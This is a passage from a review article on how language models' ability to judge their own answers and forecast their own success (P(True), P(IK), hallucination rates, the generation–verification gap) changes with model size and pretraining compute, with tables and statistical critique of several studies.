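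The study covers only five models of at most 8 billion parameters, four of them post-trained, and Phalod warns against drawing any scaling law from it. The code also compressed the parameters of larger models to four bits, so the two Qwen models may differ in precision as well as size. The DeepSeek and TinyLlama models were right on only 28% of ARC-Challenge questions, about what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that taking the option with the highest average likelihood as the model's answer didn't suit them. For any model, that option may not be the answer it would have given if asked. Some of the errors may therefore have been easy for the model to reject, which would make P(True) look better than it is.

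### Larger comparisons

A broader test comes from Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They measured P(True) in twelve openly available models that take images as well as text, from four model families with three sizes each. The models answered questions about images from five benchmarks, and then judged their own answers as true or false. The AUROCs, averaged over the benchmarks, were:

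| Family | 2 billion | 7–8 billion | 26–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The largest model in every family does best. Scores rise by an average of roughly 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, which is steady but slow. The newer training recipe raised the smallest InternVL model's score by 0.10, as much as a fourfold increase in size did in the older generation. It made almost no difference to the smallest Qwen model.

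Seifi and colleagues also scored the same answers by the entropy of the model's token probabilities, and by sampling ten further answers and measuring how much their meanings differed. Neither method improved with model size. Token entropy stayed at 0.67–0.68 and sampling at 0.73–0.75. Both should have risen if larger models' errors were simply easier to detect, so the improvement seems specific to the models' verdicts on their own answers. Even so, P(True) from the largest models only matched what sampling achieved at every size, though it took much less computation. On long answers, P(True) did slightly better, at 0.76 against 0.72.

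Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reach the opposite conclusion, that the quality of self-evaluation is largely independent of size. They tested five post-trained models on TruthfulQA and on two sets of exam questions, one general (MMLU) and one medical (MedMCQA). For P(True), the AUROCs were:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
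|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4, about 4 billion | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1, size unpublished | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The results show no upward trend with size, and the 120-billion-parameter model is at chance on all three tests. But each size is a different model with different training, and those differences could easily hide a benefit from size. Kapikiran and colleagues chose different families to avoid confounding size with training, but with only one model at each size, this choice confounds them. The prompt also asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", a standard that a correct but unhelpful answer could fail.

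GPT-OSS may have judged its answers poorly because it had to give a verdict immediately. It is a reasoning model, which normally writes out its thinking before it commits to an answer, and the distilled DeepSeek model that failed in Phalod's study had similar training. On the medical questions, the likelihood of GPT-OSS's answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.74, so its probabilities contained information that was missing from its one-letter verdict. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) tested reasoning models from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, with GPT-OSS the largest, and found that the confidence models stated in words generally predicted correctness better as size increased.

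Two other studies used confidence measures other than P(True), and their results suggest that the trend may level off or depend on the task. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5 models' stated confidence and answer probabilities predicted whether their answers were correct. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 at 7 billion. From 7 billion to 72 billion, it stayed between about 0.73 and 0.83, except for 0.67 for the largest model on TruthfulQA. Each figure comes from 200 questions, too few to detect a gain of a few hundredths, so a slow rise like the one Seifi and colleagues found could look like a plateau. The near-chance result at 1.5 billion parameters may also be due to the confidence measure, since P(True) for the Qwen2.5 model of that size reached 0.765 on ARC-Challenge in Phalod's study.

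In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) asked OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models (nano, mini and full) how likely their answers were to be correct. AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.837 and then 0.895 on the science questions of SciQ, and from 0.626 to 0.743 on a test of common sense. It fell slightly on two sets of factual questions, from 0.734 to 0.715 on Natural Questions and from 0.644 to 0.632 on SimpleQA. The two tests where it rose are multiple-choice and the two where it fell are open-ended, so the difference could come from the type of knowledge or the format.

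Nearly all these recent models are post-trained, and the reason is practical. Wang and colleagues found that pretrained checkpoints of 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly when asked to state their confidence without examples or further training. Kadavath and colleagues got useful verdicts from base models by putting worked examples in the prompt, but the newer studies have not repeated that experiment across a larger family. For P(True) in base models, the main evidence on scale still comes from the four Anthropic models of 2022.

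## Do larger models know in advance which questions they can answer?

P(IK) is a model's forecast of whether it will answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. A program could use a good forecast to decide whether to pass the question to a stronger model or a person before generating an answer. The evidence on how P(IK) changes with scale starts with the same four Anthropic base models as the evidence on P(True).

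### Training the forecast

To estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a small output, called a value head, to each model. They trained and read it only at the last token of the question, after the model has processed the whole question but before it starts to answer.

Each TriviaQA question in the training data came with thirty labels, one for each sampled answer. If k of the thirty answers are right and the model gives the question a P(IK) of q, the loss on those labels is

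L(q) = −k × log q − (30 − k) × log(1 − q).

The loss is smallest when q = k/30, the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, so training on yes-or-no labels pushes P(IK) towards that fraction. The fraction only estimates the model's true success rate. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from thirty samples will typically be off by about nine percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues found the labels so noisy that they needed unusually large batches of 7,680 labels per parameter update.

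The finetuning changed the whole model, so the results show what a pretrained model can learn about its own successes with further training. A larger model might do better partly because it is better at learning new classification tasks. The researchers also considered having models write their confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

P(IK) estimates the chance that a model will answer correctly, which a model can sometimes do without knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 could pick any integer in that range at random and still be right about three times in four.

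### From trivia to other tasks

On TriviaQA questions that were not in the training data, P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated, while the smallest models had larger calibration errors. In a harder test, models finetuned only on trivia were evaluated on arithmetic, the missing words of Lambada, and Python functions collected from GitHub. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three tasks.

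Comparing AUROC across model sizes needs some care, because whether a question counts as known depends on each model's own samples. The 800-million-parameter model and the 52-billion-parameter one therefore have to sort the same questions into different groups. If a small model can add single digits and do little else, its AUROC on arithmetic depends on how well it separates a few very easy questions from the rest, while a larger model has to separate the harder questions it can answer from those it can't. The rise in AUROC with size is good evidence that larger models predict their own results better, but the models are not all tested on the same sorting task.

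Kadavath and colleagues also compared training the largest model on trivia alone with training it on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python. Neither training set included GSM8K, and they tested only the largest model on it because the problems were so hard.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
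| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia carried over best to arithmetic, where the length of the numbers is a strong clue to difficulty, and only weakly to the other tasks. Most of the improvement in the right-hand columns comes from training on the task itself, so it is weak evidence of generalisation. The exception is GSM8K, where AUROC rose by 0.128 even though P(IK) training included no GSM8K problems. This suggests that the model learns something transferable from more varied training.

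The probabilities carried over to new tasks less well than the ordering did. After training on trivia alone, the models were mostly underconfident on these tasks. Lambada was the worst case. P(IK) was uniformly low, even for passages the model could complete, and the Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant P(IK) of 0.5 would get. On GSM8K, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The Brier score still improved, but Kadavath and colleagues warn that the score is misleading here too, because the model fails most of the problems.

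### Sources and hints

A useful forecast should depend on the available information as well as the question. Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although P(IK) training had used only questions without articles. Adding articles also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

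Hints for GSM8K problems gave a similar result. The more of a correct worked solution the prompt contained, the higher P(IK) generally was, and the model trained on four tasks responded more consistently than the one trained on trivia. Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK). The researchers also made hints from samples of the model's own reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. These gave a lower P(IK) than correct hints, but still partly misled the models.

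These results could occur without a model knowing anything about itself. An article that contains the answer makes the question easier for any reader, so P(IK) would rise even if it measured only how hard a question is for language models in general.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues used a pair of models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset. The other had trained on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The two got many of the same TriviaQA questions right, but A alone was right on 650 test questions and B alone on 826. On those questions, their average P(IK) was:

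| Group of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other model got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have a higher average on the same group of questions, whichever was easier. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but not much, because the averages differ by only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. Even on the questions that only it got right, each model's average was below 0.5.

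Information about a particular model need not come from any special access to its own knowledge. A's labels might show that it does well on films and badly on rivers, and another model could learn the same pattern from those labels. The researchers therefore crossed the training. They finetuned both models to predict A's successes, and finetuned both again to predict B's. The AUROCs were:

| Starting model | Predicting A's successes | Predicting B's successes |
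|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

If models have special access to their own knowledge, each should be a better starting point than the other for predicting which questions it can answer. Model B was better than model A at predicting B, by 0.026, but A was no better than B at predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging.

B may have been the better starting point in general, which would have cancelled A's advantage at predicting itself. If a model gains h from predicting itself, B gains g on either set of labels, and the two effects add, then h − g = 0.0002 and h + g = 0.0257. Both h and g are then about 0.013, far less than the 0.35 or more by which all four classifiers beat guessing. Nearly all of P(IK)'s success on trivia seems to come from patterns that another model could learn equally well from the labels, though the two models'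 knowledge was so similar that a large difference was unlikely.

Both models in this test were also the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the part of P(IK) that is specific to the model grows with pretraining compute. The rise in AUROC from 800 million to 52 billion parameters could come entirely from larger models being better at recognizing which questions are hard.

### Questions that nobody can answer

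Another early approach was to test models on questions that have no definite answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 of these from websites such as Quora, including one about the fastest form of transport in 2050. They added 2,337 similar but answerable questions and named the dataset SelfAware. A program counted a response as uncertain if any part of it was similar enough to a sentence from a list of sentences that express uncertainty.

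They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of uncertain responses that were to unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain response:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 rose with model size in both OpenAI's GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT models, which had further training to follow instructions. This held whether the prompt contained the bare question, an instruction, or worked examples. GPT-4 did best without examples, scoring 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

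These scores measure how well a model recognises a type of question, which is different from knowing its own limits. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions. Admitting uncertainty about an answerable question counts as an error, even when the model doesn't know the answer. If GPT-4 had answered exactly the questions it got right and admitted uncertainty about all the others, its recall would have been perfect, but its F1 would have been about 61%, lower than its actual score. Expressing uncertainty about every question would give an F1 of 47%.

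The score also depends on how readily a model uses uncertain language. In Yin and colleagues' results, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, a finetuned version of Meta's LLaMA, scored higher than the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. Scores do rise with model size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are better at identifying which questions they can answer.

### Predicting success before a task

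*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, the model estimated its probability of success and separately attempted the task. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models had to answer without their usual hidden reasoning, because they could otherwise have solved the task before making the forecast.

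Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but in the Llama and GPT families this ability did not improve with general capability. It did appear to improve in the Claude family, where overconfidence also fell steadily, but most Claude models were still worse at it, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

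This contradicts the P(IK) trend less directly than it may seem to. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by their scores on other benchmarks, not by size or compute. Their models were post-trained and stated a probability in words, while the Anthropic base models were trained specifically to forecast their own results. Larger models may contain more information about their abilities but be no better at reporting it when simply asked.

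The same researchers tested whether experience helps. They offered a model nine coding contracts in a row, each worth $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that it could complete about half. Let TPR be the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts, and FPR the share of unsolvable ones. The average profit per contract is then

½ × (TPR − FPR) dollars.

A model that accepts every contract makes nothing, while one that perfectly predicts which contracts it can complete makes 50 cents. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only roughly half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, because it became more selective without getting better at telling which contracts it could complete, something it could do to some extent from the start. A user who saw only the growing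 profits could easily conclude that the model had learned more about its abilities.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on programming problems from SWE-Bench Verified, which take many steps to solve, and estimated their chance of success after each step. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their solution than at the first step, even though they had more information by then. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which raised AUROC early on, and more slowly on problems they failed, which later lowered it. The reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues note that two earlier studies, led by Cash and by Xu, also found many models more overconfident after answering than before.

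*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested self-prediction more broadly. The models had trouble predicting which requests they would refuse and which questions would be difficult for them. When asked to write questions they could not answer, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer, and larger models behaved similarly.

### Guessing and declining

For the newest models, the most up-to-date evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no access to search, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. Let p be the number of partially correct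 answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions declined. The hallucination rate is

i ÷ (p + i + a).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version, 1.1. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's next models had higher rates, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15%, but it used the earlier version, and figures from different versions are not comparable.

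It is tempting to read these rates as a ranking of self-knowledge, but they also depend on how willing a model is to decline. Take an invented model that faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 50% chance on 20, and a 10% chance on the other 40, and it knows these chances exactly. The only thing that changes is how confident it has to be before it answers:

| Minimum confidence | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate |
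|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 46 | 14 | 40 | 26% |
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

The model's self-knowledge is the same in every row (AUROC 0.88), but its hallucination rate ranges from 6% to 100%. When the model is more cautious, it gives up to 14 fewer correct answers. The hallucination rate doesn't reflect this loss, because a declined question counts the same whether or not the model would have answered it correctly.

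The results for the two Gemini models show how hard it is to separate caution from knowledge. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly, while Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Carbon therefore answered about twelve or thirteen more questions per hundred and got ten more right. Carbon may have more knowledge than Argon, or Argon may have declined many questions it would have got right. To find out, a researcher would have to make Argon answer the questions it declined.

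Claude Opus 5.5 seems to be at the other end of this trade-off. Artificial Analysis gives it an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. That score and its 50% hallucination rate imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. It gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also several times as many wrong ones.

A model can get a very low rate with little knowledge of any kind. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. The overall score does not fully solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

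The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had only become more cautious, it would have given fewer correct answers, so it must also have known more or chosen better when to decline. Reasoning models can also draft an answer and check it before deciding whether to give it, and the decision then depends on something like P(True) as well as P(IK).

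A test measures self-knowledge better if it also counts the questions that a model declines without good reason. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this by separating questions that a model should answer from questions that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question that it should have declined, but also 36% of those that it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2 separated the two kinds better. They declined 92% and 94% of the questions that they should have declined, and only 6% and 4% of the others. Size alone doesn't predict how often a model declines when it should, since Qwen2.5-3B declined 81% of such questions and the much larger Llama-3-8B only 11%.

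## How does the relative generation–verification gap change with pretraining compute?

P(True) and P(IK) became more accurate with model size in the four Anthropic base models, but some of that improvement may only be a better sense of which questions are hard. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a model choose among its own answers to it. Song and colleagues measured how much models gain from making that choice. They tested more than twenty base models from several developers and plotted the gains against pretraining compute.

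### The experiment

The models came from seven families: Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 01.AI's Yi-1.5. They attempted the 1,320 math problems in the GSM8K test set and 5,000 harder, competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. A program can grade both sets by checking the final answer.

Each model received four solved examples and then wrote 128 solutions to every problem, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 512 tokens. The same model then judged each solution once. On GSM8K, each model wrote and judged about 169,000 solutions.

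The trend is clearest for a format that Song and colleagues call chain-of-thought scoring, in which the model briefly justifies its judgment and then scores the solution from 1 to 10. A filter keeps solutions that score at least 8. The gap is the resulting gain in accuracy, and the relative gap is that gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted gave 10 more often than any other score, so the filter probably keeps most solutions.

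With a stable verification method such as this one, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises monotonically with pretraining compute, meaning that it never falls as compute increases within a family. They also conjecture that the rise is linear in the logarithm of compute, C:

relative gap = α + β × log₁₀ C.

β is the number of percentage points by which a model family's relative gap grows with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Song and colleagues expect β to differ between families, but they publish no fitted values and no measure of how well a straight line fits. They saw no similar trend in the absolute gap, and results were less regular when models judged answers with one-word verdicts.

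### The results on GSM8K

Pretraining compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as model size. Touvron and colleagues list 2 trillion tokens for every Llama 2 model. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 3 trillion for Qwen-1.5 and 7 trillion for Qwen-2, except for the smallest Qwen-2 model, which trained on 12 trillion. The compute figures below are 6 × parameters × tokens, assuming every Qwen-1.5 model trained on the full 3 trillion. The other columns are Song and colleagues' results for chain-of-thought scoring with a threshold of 8.

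| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 0.5 billion | 9 | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.13% |
| Qwen-1.5, 1.8 billion | 32 | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.10% |
| Qwen-1.5, 4 billion | 72 | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.92% |
| Qwen-1.5, 7 billion | 126 | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.50% |
| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 252 | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.00% |
| Qwen-1.5, 32 billion | 576 | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.40% |
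| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 1,296 | 74.6% | 2.47 | 14.96% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion | 36 | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.58% |
| Qwen-2, 1.5 billion | 63 | 48.8% | 2.78 | 9.96% |
| Qwen-2, 7 billion | 294 | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.73% |
| Qwen-2, 72 billion | 3,024 | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.34% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 84 | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.39% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 156 | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.79% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 840 | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.22% |

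The Yi-1.5 models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters had relative gaps of 6.60%, 14.29% and 16.69%. Between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models, the relative gap rose from 6.16% to 13.24% for Llama 3 and from 7.02% to 12.65% for Llama 3.1.

Larger models clearly tend to have larger relative gaps. These 21 models form 35 same-family pairs, and the larger model has the larger relative gap in 34 of them. If the relative gap were unrelated to size, it would still rise with size in one out of six families of three models, so Llama 2 or Yi-1.5 alone would be weak evidence. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have only two models each. Qwen-1.5 is much stronger evidence, because its seven models would have at most one pair out of order only one time in 720 by chance.

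The smallest models gain almost nothing from judging their own solutions. Song and colleagues write that the gap is zero or negative for these models with nearly all verification methods, and that they saw the same result in two older families, Pythia and OPT. Their tables show slightly better results for some of these models. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 0.64 points, a small improvement but about eight times its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation). They suspect that a model needs some minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can improve by judging itself.

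### The dip at 7 billion parameters

The exception among the 35 pairs is in Qwen-1.5, the best-covered family, where the relative gap falls from 6.92% at 4 billion parameters to 5.50% at 7 billion.

Chance could explain the dip. Song and colleagues report that the gap's standard deviation across problems was 5.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for the 7-billion one. With 1,320 problems, the standard errors of the average gaps are about 0.15 and 0.13 points. The absolute gap fell by 0.30 points between the two models, which is roughly one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The relative gap should be noisier, because losses on easy problems weigh heavily in it.

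The 7-billion-parameter model's results at a threshold of 9 show how unstable the relative gap can be. The model's verdicts are the same, but the program filters them more strictly. The absolute gap is still positive, at 0.70 points, but the relative gap is −0.35%. The filter improved accuracy overall but lowered it on easy problems enough to pull the average of the ratios below zero. The dip is far deeper at this threshold, with the relative gap falling from 8.12% to −0.35% before rising to 9.02% at 14 billion parameters. It falls slightly again at 32 billion.

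Song and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K experiment on the Qwen-1.5 family, sampling both the solutions and the verdicts at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The relative gap again rose with compute, almost linearly, and the absolute gap again showed no clear trend. This time they name the 14-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1 as the exception, and attribute it to the extra noise of sampling at a higher temperature. The change of exception fits their explanation, because a weakness specific to the 7-billion-parameter model should have appeared at every temperature. The gains were smaller at a temperature of 0.5, probably because the solutions to each problem differed less, which gave the filter less variety to choose from.

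### Is the rise a straight line?

A relative gap that rises with compute need not rise in a straight line. Under the log-linear conjecture, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, wherever in the family's range it happens. Llama 2 is the easiest family to check because the ratio of compute between two of its models is just the ratio of their sizes. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the slope is

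(1.79 − 0.39) ÷ log₁₀(13/7) = 1.40 ÷ 0.269 ≈ 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

From 13 to 70 billion parameters, it is

(12.22 − 1.79) ÷ log₁₀(70/13) = 10.43 ÷ 0.731 ≈ 14 points.

The slope between the last two models is nearly triple the slope between the first two, which suggests that the trend is not linear. A straight line through the smallest and largest models would put the middle model's relative gap at 3.6%, compared with the actual 1.8%. Without error bars for the relative gap, it is hard to say whether that 1.8-point difference is large.

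A good statistical fit wouldn't settle the matter either, because three points are too few to confirm or exclude the conjecture. The best straight line through the three Llama 2 points accounts for 98% of the variation in the relative gap. If the 13-billion-parameter model had shown no improvement over the 7-billion-parameter one, the best line would still have accounted for 93%.

Qwen-1.5 gives a better test. The best-fit line through its seven models rises by 6.0 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute and accounts for 89% of the variation, but the models don't scatter evenly around it. The relative gap rises by only 1.5 points between 4 and 32 billion parameters, an eightfold increase in compute, and then by 6.6 points between 32 and 72 billion, where compute a little more than doubles. A line fitted to the six smaller models predicts 11.0% for the largest, but the measured value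 is 15.0%.

Qwen-2 shows the opposite pattern, with the relative gap growing more slowly as compute increases. Based on the published numbers, the slope is about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the next, then 6, then less than 1. The first slope is steep partly because the smallest model trained on 12 trillion tokens, while the others trained on 7 trillion. If it had also trained on 7 trillion, the first slope would be about 18. Yang and colleagues explain that they produced the 12-trillion-token dataset by relaxing their quality threshold, and that training on it brought no significant improvement over the 7-trillion-token one. The extra tokens therefore increased the smallest model's compute without improving the model much.

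The flat end of the Qwen-2 curve may come from a copying mistake. Song and colleagues' tables list a gap of 2.08 points and a relative gap of 14.34% for the 72-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 8, and exactly the same two numbers for the 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 9. The paper lists the larger model's gap as 2.28 points in two other places, one of them a table that agrees with the main one for all twenty other models. At a threshold of 9, the larger model's relative gap is about eight times its absolute gap. If the same ratio holds at a threshold of 8, a gap of 2.28 points gives a relative gap of roughly 18.5%, and the last slope would be nearly 5 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute instead of less than 1.

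Yi-1.5 also flattens, gaining 7.7 points from 6 to 9 billion parameters and only 2.4 from 9 to 34 billion. Because Llama 2 bends upwards and Yi-1.5 downwards, a line summarizes the relationship about as well as any other simple shape. If every family bent the same way, a curve would probably fit better. There are too few models to establish the true shape.

A line can fit the relative gap over only part of the compute range. The relative gap can't exceed 100%, and it stays near zero for the smallest models, whereas the best line for Llama 2 is already slightly below zero at 7 billion parameters. Extending the lines to higher compute is also risky. At 10²⁷ FLOPs, the Qwen-1.5 line gives a relative gap of 30% and the Llama 2 line gives 50%, but that is more than 300 times the compute of any model in the table.

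### Different slopes, different starting points

From the smallest to the largest model, the relative gap rises by an average of 7.0 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute for Qwen-1.5 and 11.8 for Llama 2. For Qwen-2, the slope is 6.6 using the published number for the largest model and about 9 using the probable correction. If the models within each of the other families were trained on equal amounts of text, the slopes are 6.0 for Llama 3.1, 7.5 for Llama 3 and 13.4 for Yi-1.5. These results are consistent with Song and colleagues' expectation that slopes would differ, but most families have only two or three models, so some of the spread could be noise.

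Relative gaps also differ between families at similar compute. Three of the models were pretrained with between 6 × 10²² and 9 × 10²² FLOPs, and their relative gaps are 9.96% (Qwen-2 1.5B), 6.92% (Qwen-1.5 4B) and 0.39% (Llama 2 7B). In most of the families, a tenfold increase in compute adds less than the difference between the highest and lowest of these gaps. Compute is therefore a poor predictor of a model's relative gap unless the model's family is also known.

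The training text is an obvious possible explanation. The two Qwen models solved about half of the GSM8K problems, and the Llama 2 model solved 12%. Yang and colleagues report that they added much more code and mathematics to the Qwen-2 data and mixed instruction data into pretraining, as they had for earlier Qwen models. The Qwen base models had already seen examples of instructions being followed, which could help when the prompt is a page of rules for marking a solution. For these families, testing only base models doesn't fully exclude the effects of instruction training.

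### Why the absolute gap levels off

The absolute gap grows at first, then appears to level off. It is below 1 point in all five models that solved less than a third of the GSM8K problems, and between 1.7 and 3.6 points in the sixteen models that solved more than 45%. It does not rise consistently within the second group, so most of the later growth in the relative gap comes from the shrinking room for improvement.

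In Qwen-1.5, for example, the absolute gap rose only from 2.14 to 2.47 points, about 15%, between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, which halved the error rate, and the relative gap slightly more than doubled. A filter that adds about two points of accuracy removes a larger share of the errors when there are fewer of them. As with verifier B in the invented example, the relative gap can grow even if the verifier gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

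It would be a mistake to conclude that the larger models' judgment did not improve. Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's solutions, so that they could change the judge while keeping the solutions the same. For Qwen-2 with chain-of-thought scoring, the gaps in points were:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Judge: 0.5 billion | Judge: 1.5 billion | Judge: 7 billion | Judge: 72 billion |
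|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7 billion | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72 billion | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

Along each row, the solutions stay the same while the judge gets larger, and the gap rises every time. Filtering the smallest model's solutions raises accuracy by 0.64 points when that model judges them itself and by 21.60 points when the largest model does. Accuracy before filtering is the same along the row, so the rise can't come from a change in the room for improvement. This is the study's cleanest evidence that larger models judge solutions better, although most of it concerns judging another model's work.

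The judge stays the same down each column, and the gap mostly falls as the solutions come from larger models. One reason is again that better solutions leave less room for improvement. But the largest judge also removes a smaller share of the errors. Its average gap is 29% of the average room for improvement on the smallest model's solutions and 12% on its own. If it were equally good at spotting errors in both, this share should rise with accuracy. Larger models' mistakes therefore seem harder to detect, as Kadavath and colleagues also found.

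In self-verification, the same model writes and judges the answers, so the relevant gaps are on the diagonal. They are 0.64, 2.78, 1.97 and 2.28 points as the model grows. After the first increase in size, harder-to-catch errors roughly offset better judging. Larger Llama 2 models are also better judges, but the effect of the writer's size is less regular. As a judge, the 70-billion-parameter model added 4.51 points to the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.96 to that of the 13-billion-parameter model, and 3.44 to its own.

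### One verdict per solution

Song and colleagues sampled one mark for each solution and used it in place of the average of many. This doesn't affect the results for a model that always gives a solution the same mark, but a model whose marks vary will reject some good solutions and accept some bad ones by chance.

To measure how much verdicts varied, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each of eight solutions per GSM8K problem 64 times, this time as either correct or incorrect. If a fraction p of the verdicts on a solution are "correct", their variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. In the larger models, the variance was near zero for most solutions, though the pattern differed from model to model.

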